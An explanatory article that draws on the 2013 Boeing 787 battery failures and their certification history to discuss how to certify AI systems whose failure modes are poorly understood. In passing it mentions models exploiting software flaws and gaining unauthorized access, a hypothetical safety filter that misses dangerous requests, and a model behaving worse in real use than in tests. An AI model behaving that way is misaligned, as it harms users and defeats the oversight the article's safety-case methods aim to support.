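# What the Boeing 787 battery failures teach about certifying AI systems whose failure modes are poorly understood

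## What happened to the Boeing 787 battery, and how it had been approved

In January 2013, the lithium-ion batteries of two Boeing 787 airliners failed within nine days, one on the ground in Boston and one in the air over Japan. Boeing had spent eight years taking the aircraft through type certification, the process in which a manufacturer shows that a design meets safety rules and a regulator approves it. Based on that work, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expected that such a failure would almost never happen. Investigators later worked out how the damage spread through each battery, but they could not determine what had started it.

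Engineers and officials who judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems must often similarly decide whether a system is safe enough when nobody fully knows how it can fail. The 787 is a useful case because American and Japanese investigators published an unusually detailed history of the battery's approval, including the reasoning that turned out to be wrong.

### The two events

The first failure happened on 7 January 2013 at Logan International Airport in Boston, aboard a Japan Airlines 787 that had just arrived from Tokyo. Japan Airlines had taken delivery of the aircraft on 20 December, and it had flown only 169 hours. By 10:20 a.m., the 183 passengers and 11 crew had left and cleaners were working in the cabin.

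According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the voltage of one battery began to fall at 10:21:01. Thirty-six seconds later, the auxiliary power unit (APU) shut down. The APU, a small engine in the tail, was the aircraft's only source of electricity at the time. A cleaner reported smoke. A mechanic opened the electronics bay under the rear cabin and found heavy smoke coming from the lid of the battery case and two flames, each about three inches long, at the connector on the front of the case.

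The mechanic's extinguisher did not put the fire out. Firefighters needed about an hour and forty minutes to bring it under control, and one of them suffered a minor burn when the battery, in his word, "exploded". They had to cut away a metal shield and the battery's connectors to remove the battery. The 787's ventilation system could push smoke overboard, but its valves were electric and lost power when the APU shut down.

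The second failure came on 16 January, on an All Nippon Airways flight from Yamaguchi to Tokyo with 137 people aboard. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) records that the voltage of the main battery dropped from 31 volts to 11 in eight seconds as the aircraft climbed through 32,000 feet. The pilots smelled burning, a smoke detector went off, and about a minute after the voltage first dropped the captain decided to divert to Takamatsu, where the aircraft landed at 08:47. After controllers saw smoke, the captain ordered an evacuation by the emergency slides, in which four passengers suffered minor injuries. The main battery was wrecked, but the investigators found that the damage had not led to a fire. The battery had been in service for about 456 flight hours, longer than the one in Boston.

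The FAA then ordered American operators to stop flying the 787 until they had modified the battery system, and authorities elsewhere did the same. It was the agency's first grounding of an entire line of aircraft since 1979, according to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*. AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014) reports that the grounding lasted more than three months. It ended with a redesigned battery installation.

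### The battery and the way it failed

Earlier airliners generally used nickel-cadmium batteries. For the 787, which relies on electricity for work that other aircraft do with compressed air, Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries because they are light for the energy they hold. Each aircraft had two batteries of the same model, so any weakness in the design was present twice. The main battery, in the forward electronics bay, supplies selected equipment on the ground and in flight. The other, in the rear bay, starts the auxiliary power unit (APU). The APU battery failed in the Boston incident, and the main battery failed in the Takamatsu incident.

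Each battery weighs about 28 kilograms and has eight cells, wired in series and packed in two rows of four inside an aluminium case. Each cell is a steel box holding three flattened rolls. Unrolled, each is about nine metres long and consists of a copper foil coated with carbon, an aluminium foil coated with lithium cobalt oxide, and thin sheets of porous plastic, called separators, that keep the foils apart. A flammable liquid electrolyte fills the cell and carries lithium between the foils as the battery charges and discharges. Each cell also has a scored metal disc that breaks open if the pressure inside rises too far, and a cell whose disc has broken open is said to have "vented".

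An internal short circuit is an unintended electrical path inside a cell, for example through a hole in a separator. Current flows through this path and heats the cell. The separator melts at about 130°C, which can bring more of the two foils into contact. Above a certain temperature, the materials in the cell react with one another and release heat. If they release heat faster than the cell can shed it, the temperature rises uncontrollably, a process called thermal runaway. The battery's monitoring circuits could detect overcharging and cut off the charger, but that does not stop a current flowing entirely inside one cell.

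Propagation is the spread of thermal runaway from one cell to its neighbours. The NTSB concluded that thermal runaway in one cell of the Boston battery spread to the other seven. Heat alone may not explain such a spread. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought it very likely that the first cell to fail at Takamatsu swelled, melted its insulation and touched a metal brace inside the case. The case was electrically connected to the airframe, so heavy currents could then flow through it, and the resulting arcs helped destroy the rest of the battery.

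### How the battery won approval

Boeing was responsible for integrating the 787's electrical equipment and showing the FAA that the equipment complied with the rules. It hired Thales Avionics Electrical Systems, a French company, to design the power conversion system, which included both batteries. Thales hired GS Yuasa, of Kyoto, to develop and manufacture the batteries. The FAA's certification office in Seattle oversaw the work.

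American law allows the FAA to delegate examinations and tests. Boeing engineers with FAA authorization reviewed reports and made some of the findings on the agency's behalf, though only the FAA could issue the certificate. Oversight of manufacturing was also indirect. Thales audited GS Yuasa in 2011 and 2012, but Boeing and the FAA did not audit the company until after the failures.

Boeing applied for a type certificate on 28 March 2003, before anyone had chosen the type of battery. In September 2004 it told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries. No large airliner then had permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA concluded that its existing battery rules did not adequately cover the ways such batteries could fail. In such cases the agency writes special conditions, which are safety rules for one aircraft design with a novel feature. It published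 a draft in April 2007 and issued nine final conditions on 28 September 2007, including one on runaway heating.

Boeing then had to show that the design met these conditions as well as the ordinary rules. It did so partly through qualification tests, which check a design against its written requirements, and partly through a safety assessment dated 16 September 2009. In such an assessment, engineers first list the ways a system's failure could endanger the aircraft and grade these hazards by severity. They then work out what would follow if each part failed, and which failures or combinations of failures could cause each hazard. Finally, they compare the estimated probability of each hazard with the limit for its grade.

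Two of these grades matter for the battery:

| Grade | Typical outcome | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths | Under 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Under 1 in 10 million per flight hour |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. Such a fleet would see one event about every three years at the hazardous limit, and one in more than three centuries at the catastrophic limit. The grade an engineer assigns to a failure therefore changes its permitted rate by a factor of a hundred. Boeing graded a battery that vents with fire as catastrophic, and one that vents or smokes without fire as hazardous. It listed internal short circuits among the causes of the hazardous failure.

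The battery had already had problems by then. In November 2006 a development unit caught fire at Securaplane Technologies, the American company making the charger. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, and Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa attributed that failure to an internal short circuit that followed repeated over-discharging and fast recharging. GS Yuasa and Thales changed the design after each event, mainly by adding protection against improper charging, and completed the last round of qualification tests in June 2010. The FAA approved the aircraft on 26 August 2011, and airlines began to receive it the following month, about sixteen months before the fire in Boston.

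### What the investigators could and could not establish

The NTSB concluded that the incident was probably caused by an internal short circuit in one cell of the APU battery, which led to thermal runaway that spread to the adjacent cells and released smoke and fire. As part of the probable cause, it also faulted Boeing for not including design requirements to limit the most severe effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission during certification.

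Investigators did not find the cause of the short circuit. They narrowed its origin to one of two neighbouring cells, numbers 5 and 6, by examining the damage and comparing the recorded voltages with those from laboratory tests. They also ruled out overcharging, an external short circuit and an outside source of heat. But the fire had destroyed much of the evidence inside the cells, and months of testing on other batteries did not reveal the precise mechanism.

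Investigators found several possible causes. NTSB staff who visited GS Yuasa's factory saw a flattening process that could wrinkle the foils, welding that threw off small metal particles near open cells, and scanning equipment too coarse to detect either kind of defect reliably. In tests at high current, a riveted joint in one cell became hot enough to melt the nearby separator. The Japanese investigators also noted that all three known failures, including one in January 2014 that stayed within a single cell, had occurred in cold January weather. Low temperature is thought to favour deposits of metallic lithium inside a cell.

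France's accident investigation bureau, which took part because Thales is a French company, disputed much of this in comments that the NTSB printed with its report. It pointed out that investigators had found no metal particles when they took the Boston battery apart, that chemical analysis of the suspicious silvery deposits had found no metallic lithium, and that the joint had overheated at power levels above those in Boeing's specification. It considered the short circuit only a "way point" in the chain of events and wanted the NTSB's formal findings to state that the root cause had not been identified. The Japan Transport Safety Board was similarly cautious about Takamatsu. It called an internal short circuit the probable source of the heat but said it had not identified the mechanism.

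The French objection is fair about the physics, but it does not weaken the second part of the NTSB's finding, because the missing requirements concerned what happens after a short circuit, whatever starts it. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa knew that cells could short-circuit internally, but they were wrong about how often this would happen and how far the damage would go.

### The two kinds of AI system

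An embedded machine-learning component is a trained model that does one fixed, narrow job inside a larger product, such as locating the runway in a camera image. Its developers stop training it before approval, and a regulator can assess it as part of the product. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be put to many uses that its developer never specified, and companies often offer it directly to the public.

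In both cases, engineers choose the data and the objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (many billions in a large model) until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the rule that turns a particular input into a particular output. This is the main reason the failure modes of trained models are considered poorly understood. A battery engineer can go through a cell part by part and ask, for example, what happens if the separator tears, but inspecting a model's numbers does not yet produce a reliable list of the ways it will fail. The problem is smaller for an embedded component, because its designers can at least describe the inputs it should receive and what would count as an error. For a general-purpose model, even that description is incomplete.

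Developers therefore learn about a model largely by trying it. An evaluation, usually run before release, tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The results can serve as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case has to state its objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. One sample objective in the paper, of a kind familiar to aviation engineers, is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 1 in 10 million.

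The simplest such argument is that a model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, and evaluations can support it fairly directly. It becomes harder to sustain as models improve. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists documented cases of models finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to databases. A developer whose model is capable of serious harm has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities harmfully. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

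General-purpose AI models have no general type certification. In the United States, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies section 3(c) as the order's most important clause. That section bars reading the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

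In practice, the government has been stricter than the text. Also in June, it used export controls to force two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers the review a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Even if that is right, the review lacks a basic element of type certification, a public set of rules that a maker can design to. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, noted in October that the administration had not released its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

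California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California lets developers design their own risk practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals on 4 December. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. None of the three has become law. Meanwhile, a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

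## Writing safety requirements before the failure modes are known

According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), which contains the 787's battery rules, the agency introduced new rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after fires and failures became more common as the batteries spread through small aircraft. The FAA had to write the rules for the 787's lithium-ion batteries before it had similar failures to learn from. It correctly named thermal runaway as the outcome to prevent, but Boeing and its suppliers never turned that rule into a requirement for how the battery must behave once a cell has gone into runaway.

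### The FAA's rules for a new kind of battery

The FAA set out its concerns on 31 March 2006 in an issue paper, a working document in which it reviews whether existing rules fit a new design. Commercial aviation had little experience with lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA drew on the problems that makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had had with overcharging, over-discharging and flammable electrolyte. According to the NTSB, the paper also described lithium-ion batteries as "significantly more susceptible to internal failures" that lead to thermal runaway than nickel-cadmium or lead-acid batteries. The FAA had identified the danger, and its possible origin inside the cell, almost seven years before the Boston fire.

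Condition 2 of the nine special conditions that followed dealt with this danger most directly. The design of the batteries "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This requirement applies no matter what starts the heating, and it makes no exception for unlikely failures. Conditions 1 and 3, by contrast, excuse certain failures, such as those of the charging system, if the maker shows them to be "extremely remote".

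Condition 6 required provisions to prevent the heat of a short circuit in the battery or its individual cells from harming the aircraft's structure or essential systems. Condition 7 prescribed equipment: an automatic control on the charging rate, and a system that senses a problem, gives a warning and disconnects the battery from its charger. The other conditions covered safe temperatures during charging and discharging, escaping gases and fluids, a low-charge warning for the crew, and maintenance.

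The explanation the FAA published with the conditions was narrower than condition 2. The sentence about internal failures appeared under the heading "Overcharging", and the next sentence said the problem applied especially to overcharging. When the agency summarised its new requirements, it mentioned the hazards of overcharging and over-discharging but not internal short circuits. An engineer who read this text to learn the purpose of condition 2 would have focused mainly on the charger.

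The Air Line Pilots Association, whose comments are the only ones the FAA discussed, asked the agency to make clear that a battery fire was unacceptable "in any situation" and to require a means for the crew to put one out. It attached a September 2006 FAA study that found a fairly small fire could heat a lithium-ion cell until it forcefully vented its flammable electrolyte. The FAA replied that the conditions were intended to prevent battery fires and that conditions 1, 2 and 6 covered the ways the batteries could fail. It issued all nine conditions as proposed.

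### How the rule became a protection against overcharging

The FAA had to approve Boeing's methods for showing compliance. Much depended on Boeing's safety assessment, which set the requirements for preventing breaches of the conditions.

The assessment separated venting with fire from venting without it, although a cell in runaway breaches Condition 2 whether or not anything burns. Boeing found several causes of venting without fire: overheating from outside, external and internal short circuits, recharging after over-discharge, charging too fast and charging in the cold. It found only one known cause of venting with fire, which was overcharging. It did not include internal short circuits because the companies assumed that runaway in one cell would not spread to the others.

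The requirements followed from this analysis. Overcharging had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and the battery's monitoring unit and other protective circuits together had to prevent any undetected overcharge. Boeing also limited the probability of emitting gas or smoke to one in 10 million and of spilling flammable fluid to one in a billion. The absolute prohibition on runaway had become probability limits and strong protection against one cause, overcharging.

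Boeing, with help from Thales, wrote the battery's detailed requirements into a specification control drawing, which defined what the suppliers had to build. The drawing did not specify how the battery should perform with one cell in thermal runaway, so nobody planned a qualification test for that condition. GS Yuasa overcharged the battery, over-discharged it, short-circuited its terminals and stored it at high temperature, but none of these tests drove a cell into runaway.

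GS Yuasa had put space and insulation between the cells to stop heat from spreading, but these were not enough in the Boston and Takamatsu incidents. The specification did not fully tie these features to a measurable standard, and the qualification tests did not check whether they worked.

The omission may have been easier to miss because the FAA and Boeing agreed on a programme for showing compliance before the final rules existed. According to Boeing, the FAA approved a revised certification plan on 8 January 2007 and allowed the planned tests and analyses to go ahead, more than eight months before it issued the final conditions. This does not prove that anyone neglected condition 2. The FAA drafts special conditions with the applicant's full participation, so Boeing knew what was coming, and it had to keep its certification plan up to date.

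### A temperature limit from a different battery

Condition 1 required "safe cell temperatures" during charging and discharging. Boeing set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 158°F (70°C), the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft models.

After the incidents, investigators measured the temperature at which the 787's cells began to heat themselves. They used a chamber that warms a cell slowly and keeps it from exchanging heat with its surroundings, so any further rise in temperature must come from reactions inside the cell. According to the NTSB, self-heating began at 144°F (62°C), 14 degrees Fahrenheit below Boeing's limit, and was very slow at first. Above 176°F (80°C), a fully charged cell warmed itself by more than 0.04°F a minute.

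Even slow self-heating is dangerous, because the damage accumulates. Earlier research had found that some commercial cells, held at their self-heating temperature, deteriorated for two days before going into thermal runaway. GS Yuasa had not looked for self-heating when it determined a safe temperature. It heated some cells until they vented and held others at lower temperatures for various periods without any venting. The NTSB considered these tests inadequate because the cells might not have stayed hot long enough.

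France's accident investigation bureau disputed the 144°F (62°C) figure. At about that temperature, the cells were warming by roughly 0.01°C a minute, half the lowest rate that the instrument could reliably detect, according to its manufacturer. In a fully charged cell, the heating reached the detectable rate only at 85°C, 15°C above Boeing's limit. If the bureau is right, the investigators reliably measured self-heating only at temperatures above that limit.

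That would have been luck, though, because Boeing's limit matched that of a battery with a different chemistry. Aviation industry standards did not explain how to find a safe temperature for a lithium-ion cell. Methods for doing so existed elsewhere, such as in a 2006 Sandia National Laboratories manual for testing electric vehicle batteries.

The monitoring was also less direct than the wording of condition 1 suggests. The battery had temperature sensors on only two of the metal bars that connect its cells. When investigators simulated repeated starts of the auxiliary power unit, the bars were cooler than the cells and warmed up later. One cell overheated without the monitoring unit detecting it.

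Aviation has a stricter default for the software tools that engineers use in certification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that under the DO-330 standard, an applicant who moves a tool to a new operating environment must requalify it unless they show that the new environment is equivalent. A similar default for design limits would have required Boeing to justify using the nickel-cadmium figure for lithium-ion cells.

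AI developers could adopt it too, because they often have tests and limits left over from earlier models. Suppose a developer decided a chatbot was safe to release if it refused 95% of harmful requests. The developer would need to justify that figure again if the next model could also run commands on a computer, where a single failure may do far more damage.

### Rules about outcomes and rules about mechanisms

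Condition 2 is an outcome rule, which prohibits a result whatever its cause, while condition 7 is a mechanism rule, which requires protection against a particular cause.

A mechanism rule is easy to check because an engineer can, for example, overcharge a battery and see whether the protection disconnects it. But the rule covers only the causes its writers knew about. Overcharging did not cause the Boston failure, so the charging controls that condition 7 required may have worked as intended while the battery burned. If the FAA had written only mechanism rules, the 787 battery could have complied with all of them and still failed as it did.

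An outcome rule covers causes that nobody has thought of, but it does not specify what to test. Someone has to translate it into detailed requirements using the current, incomplete list of causes, which is how Condition 2 lost its breadth.

The FAA's later *Special conditions* (2022) for lithium batteries combine the two kinds of rule. They require safe cell temperatures "under all foreseeable operating conditions", which is broader than the 2007 wording, and they prohibit runaway in the same sentence that requires control of each cell's charge rate. This is risky because an applicant who demonstrates good charge control may appear to have complied with the whole sentence.

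An engineer might reasonably object that outcome rules are too vague to verify. No finite number of tests can show that a design "precludes" runaway. Two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and a manufacturer might not learn what the rule required until after an accident. Zietsman lists the qualities a requirement must have under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard. They include being unambiguous and verifiable, and Condition 2 would do badly on both.

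The objection is correct if condition 2 itself has to be the pass mark for a test. The pass mark can instead be a requirement derived from condition 2, as long as it is specific enough to test and still does not depend on the cause. For a battery, testers can force one cell into thermal runaway by any reliable method and check that the installation keeps any fire, electrolyte or debris that escapes the case from causing harm. The NTSB recommended a test of this kind in May 2014. Engineers can run it without knowing what starts an internal short circuit.

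Under this solution, the test allows one cell to go into runaway, even though condition 2, read literally, forbids it. Some such concession was probably unavoidable, since nobody can guarantee that a cell will never short-circuit. A regulator should make the concession openly, in the rule or in its agreement with the manufacturer, so that reviewers know the design now depends on stopping runaway from spreading between cells.

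### Keeping a record from the rule to the test

Traceability means keeping a record that links each rule to the hazard, assumption, requirement and test that correspond to it. The NTSB concluded that unclear traceability probably contributed to the FAA's failure to recognize that the battery needed a thermal runaway test.

Boeing gave the FAA documents that listed how it proposed to show compliance with each of the nine conditions. The documents did not state which hazards each condition concerned, what Boeing had assumed about those hazards, or which requirement in the battery specification dealt with them. The NTSB reviewed the available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA and found no discussion of the assumption that thermal runaway would not spread, or of how the planned tests related to it. In its guidance for certification staff, the FAA did not yet ask for links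 between conditions, hazards, assumptions and requirements.

In the table below, the 787 row reconstructs what a record for condition 2 would have contained. The AI row is a hypothetical record with the same kind of gap, for a developer that relies on a filter to block dangerous requests.

| System | Rule | Hazard | Assumption | Requirement | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 battery | Condition 2: the design must preclude self-sustaining heating | The battery vents with smoke and fire | Only overcharging leads to fire | Prevent undetected overcharging | Overcharge the battery | No requirement for performance with one cell in runaway |
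| General-purpose AI model | The model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon | A user obtains working instructions | Dangerous requests resemble those the developer has collected | The filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of requests | Run the list through the filter | No requirement for what happens when a request gets past the filter |

Each step in these rows, from rule to assumption to requirement to test, seems reasonable given the one before it. A reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the test, which covers one cause, with the rule, which covers every cause.

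The remedy for the AI model is similar to the one for the battery. Testers can switch the filter off, measure how much help the model then gives, and check whether any other safeguard detects or stops the misuse. The result is useful even if nobody can predict which request will defeat the filter.

For the most critical aviation software, as Zietsman describes, DO-178C requires engineers to trace each system requirement through two levels of software requirements to the source code and tests, and to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. Tracing the 787 battery's parts back to requirements in the same way would have led engineers to the insulation between the cells, a safety feature without an adequate requirement behind it.

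Traceability records an engineer's reasoning but does not correct it. Someone who believed that only overcharging causes fire could have filled in the 787 row and seen nothing wrong. The NTSB still thought the exercise would probably have revealed the missing requirement, and Boeing's own analysis supports this view because it listed internal short circuits as a cause of venting. Anyone who started from the self-sustaining heating that condition 2 prohibits, instead of from fire, would have had to consider such short circuits. A complete table would not have helped if no one had known that cells could short-circuit internally.

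### Who turns aviation's AI rules into tests

Conventional certification assumes that engineers can break a requirement down step by step until they reach a part or a line of code, but the last step fails with a trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of learning-based systems may be difficult to describe fully in this way. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), two aviation standards bodies, identify the same gap in their slides. Existing methods rely on source code that engineers can trace to a function, whereas a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data.

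The main difficulty with an embedded machine-learning component is that engineers do not derive its behaviour from written requirements, though discussions of this problem often blame randomness. Once its developers stop training it, such a component normally gives the same output for the same input. A runway detector can be perfectly repeatable even though no engineer derived its answer to any particular image from a requirement. The MAA (2025), which regulates British military aviation, recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft systems rely on models that stay fixed and operate within a defined domain. This ensures that test results still apply to the model in service, but it does not connect the model's behaviour to the requirements.

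EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The most general requirement concerns the outcome. The developer must provide evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared domain. Much of the rest concerns the development process, including how developers select and label data, test robustness, control changes and monitor the system in service. The applicant describes the function, the operating limits and the supporting evidence, and so largely determines the tests. The regulator then judges whether those tests are sufficient.

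In its conference paper, EASA suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. One is how the evidence is linked to the safety assessment, a link the FAA lacked for condition 2. Another is what the system should not be used for.

The amount of safety evidence required depends on an early classification. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and also adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety. This is sensible, but a wrong classification can make the requirements too weak. Boeing treated an internal short circuit as a cause of the less severe hazard, so the requirements for that failure were weaker.

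These rules are not yet in force. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, and the comment period closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The AI Act, as quoted in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also requires developers of high-risk systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" when people use the system as intended. How well this protects people depends on how a developer lists the risks. For the 787 battery, a list of known causes of fire would have included only overcharging, while a list of foreseeable outcomes would have included thermal runaway from an internal failure, because the FAA had written it down in 2006.

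SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a standard to help manufacturers develop and certify machine-learning components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the drafters were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. According to Zietsman, engineers using the standard would show that they have fully described the conditions in which the model will operate, trace the model back to its data instead of tracing code to requirements, and set statistical limits on the model's errors.

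The draft therefore mainly covers process, and manufacturers would still have to devise the specific tests. EUROCAE plans to publish the accompanying use cases and supporting information in June 2027, so the first manufacturers to apply the standard may have to work without them.

Vagueness is already a problem for developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint posted a day after EASA published its proposal, notes that EASA's approach relies on defining one operational domain for the whole system and another for the model, but gives developers no further guidance on these concepts. The preprint proposes a method for defining them. These definitions determine what developers test. If the declared domain of a runway detector does not mention wet runways at night, the detector can meet all its requirements without being tested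 on them.

### Who turns rules for general-purpose models into tests

Developers of general-purpose models have even more freedom to choose their tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and mainly lists harmful outcomes. Developers must look for other risks but always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Each developer then defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and designs or commissions the evaluations. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance, much as the FAA reviewed the methods Boeing proposed.

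Several developers have also published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

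Like an outcome rule, such a threshold applies however the model acquired the ability. It does not cover dangerous abilities that the framework fails to list, and it does not specify what the safeguards must achieve. The developer writes the threshold, chooses the evaluations used to test for it, and decides whether the model has reached it. To check that decision, an outsider needs the kind of record shown in the table above, including the assumption that connects an evaluation score to the help the model would give in the real world.

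Zietsman suggests applying traceability to the written instructions that govern a model, such as the system prompt a company gives it before a user's first message. These texts stay fixed even when the model's answers vary, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, state how to verify it, and specify when the instructions need review. Zietsman reports that 37% of the AI governance documents in a companion study fell below a minimum structural standard, though the standard comes from Zietsman's own framework. Better instructions would make a developer's intentions easier to check but would not show that the model follows them.

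Sometimes an evaluation cannot settle whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Under that policy, a developer can add protection without a decisive test, but it needs to state in advance what evidence would count as ruling out the danger. Otherwise, it can lower the standard when a release date approaches.

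## Stating and checking the assumptions behind a safety argument

Boeing and its suppliers expected that a 787 battery cell with an internal short circuit would vent smoke without catching fire or setting off its neighbours. The battery's safety argument depended on this assumption, which was wrong. The safety assessment never stated the assumption, so its reviewers never had to decide whether to accept it.

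### The unstated assumption

Boeing recognised that a short circuit in one cell might lead to thermal runaway in others, according to the NTSB, but Boeing and its suppliers ruled this out based on a single development test in November 2006.

Thales and Boeing then based the assessment on that conclusion. They included internal short circuits in their fault trees, which trace each hazard back to its causes, but assumed that the worst result would be one vented cell. The analysis did not consider that a short circuit could lead to a battery fire, so nobody estimated how likely such a fire was or worked out how it would affect the aircraft.

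Such an omission is hard to find by checking what is written down. A reviewer could have checked every branch of the fault tree and all the arithmetic and found no mistake.

Boeing rated internal short circuits as hazardous rather than catastrophic, which was right only if thermal runaway did not spread. Relying on that assumption lowered the rating, which made the assumption seem less important. Engineers should therefore decide how much evidence an assumption needs by considering how severe the failure would be if the assumption were false.

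Boeing's FAA-authorized engineers and the FAA's own certification engineers both reviewed the assessment. The NTSB found that several independent reviews had missed the problem, which is consistent with its absence from the meeting minutes.

Reviews, like backup systems on an aircraft, protect against failure only if they fail independently, so adding reviewers helps less than one might expect when they all start from the same incomplete document. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) describes an airliner that had four generator control units, so the loss of one should not have mattered. All four sat close together beneath a galley, and an overflowing sink ruined them all.

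In March 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team that had examined the whole aircraft reported that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. Both organisations had missed the assumption in their own reviews. The NTSB published its critical report eight months later.

### What the existing guidance required

Boeing had instructions for managing assumptions in ARP 4754, a 1996 industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. Boeing also told the FAA that it had prepared the assessment using a draft of the agency's advisory circular AC 25.1309, known as the Arsenal draft.

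Under ARP 4754, engineers state each assumption, share it with the people who depend on it, and justify it with data. They can check it by review, analysis or test. The NTSB added that the more a wrong assumption would endanger the aircraft, the more rigorous the check must be.

Both documents also covered what to do when there is not enough evidence for an assumption. The Arsenal draft called for "extra conservatism" in the analysis or the design if engineers could not fully justify a critical assumption. ARP 4754 suggested showing that the design limits the consequences if the assumption is wrong.

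The 787 assessment did not identify the assumption that thermal runaway in one cell would not spread to others, or explain why it should hold in all operating conditions. Stating the assumption would not have been enough, because the companies had only one test to support it. The NTSB thought Boeing should have assumed that runaway could spread and analysed the effects. If it had, reviewers would probably have demanded either much more testing or a design that could safely withstand the failure of all eight cells.

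The second option is especially useful for technology that nobody fully understands, because it works whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose an AI developer assumes that its model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but cannot prove it. The developer can restrict the model's access to files, money and other computers, which limits the damage if the model behaves worse in real use.

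The NTSB asked Boeing to change how it develops safety assessments for new technology and the FAA to train its engineers to look for unjustified assumptions. It also wanted applicants to discuss their key assumptions in certification planning meetings, when there is still time to add a test.

### What a procedure cannot supply

An engineer can apply these rules only to an assumption that someone has noticed. McCormick and colleagues, a retired certification specialist and four NASA researchers, argue that following standards such as ARP 4754 does not ensure safety by itself, because the standards rely on practitioners who have spent careers studying accidents. When a technology is new, analysts may not know enough to understand what a design decision implies, particularly early in a project, so a possibility they should rule out may never occur to them.

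The companies had considered the possibility that thermal runaway would spread and dismissed it, though a battery specialist might have told them that one test was too few. Analysts may not have thought of the electrical connection between the battery case and the airframe, which mattered at Takamatsu but was missing from the companies' tests.

In May 2014, the NTSB recommended that, when practicable, the FAA set up a panel of independent technical experts to advise on certifying new technology. The panel would start as early as possible in a certification programme so that current research could influence the choice of tests. The FAA replied in August that it was arranging internal meetings on how best to do this.

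The 787 programme had ample contact with battery experts. In 2006, the FAA chartered a committee to write a standard for aircraft lithium-ion batteries, with members from the armed forces, airlines and manufacturers, including Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa. The committee published its standard in 2008, but after the Boston fire the FAA said it needed revising, partly to add a test that drives one cell into thermal runaway. Writing a general standard is different from questioning a particular design, and several of the committee's members had a stake in what such questioning would find. The NTSB's proposed panel would have been independent and would have advised on how to show that a new technology was safe.

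McCormick and colleagues advise tracing disagreements between experts to the assumptions, models or methods behind them. This is more useful than taking a vote, because the minority may have noticed an assumption that the majority are making without realising it.

### Recording assumptions and doubts in an AI safety case

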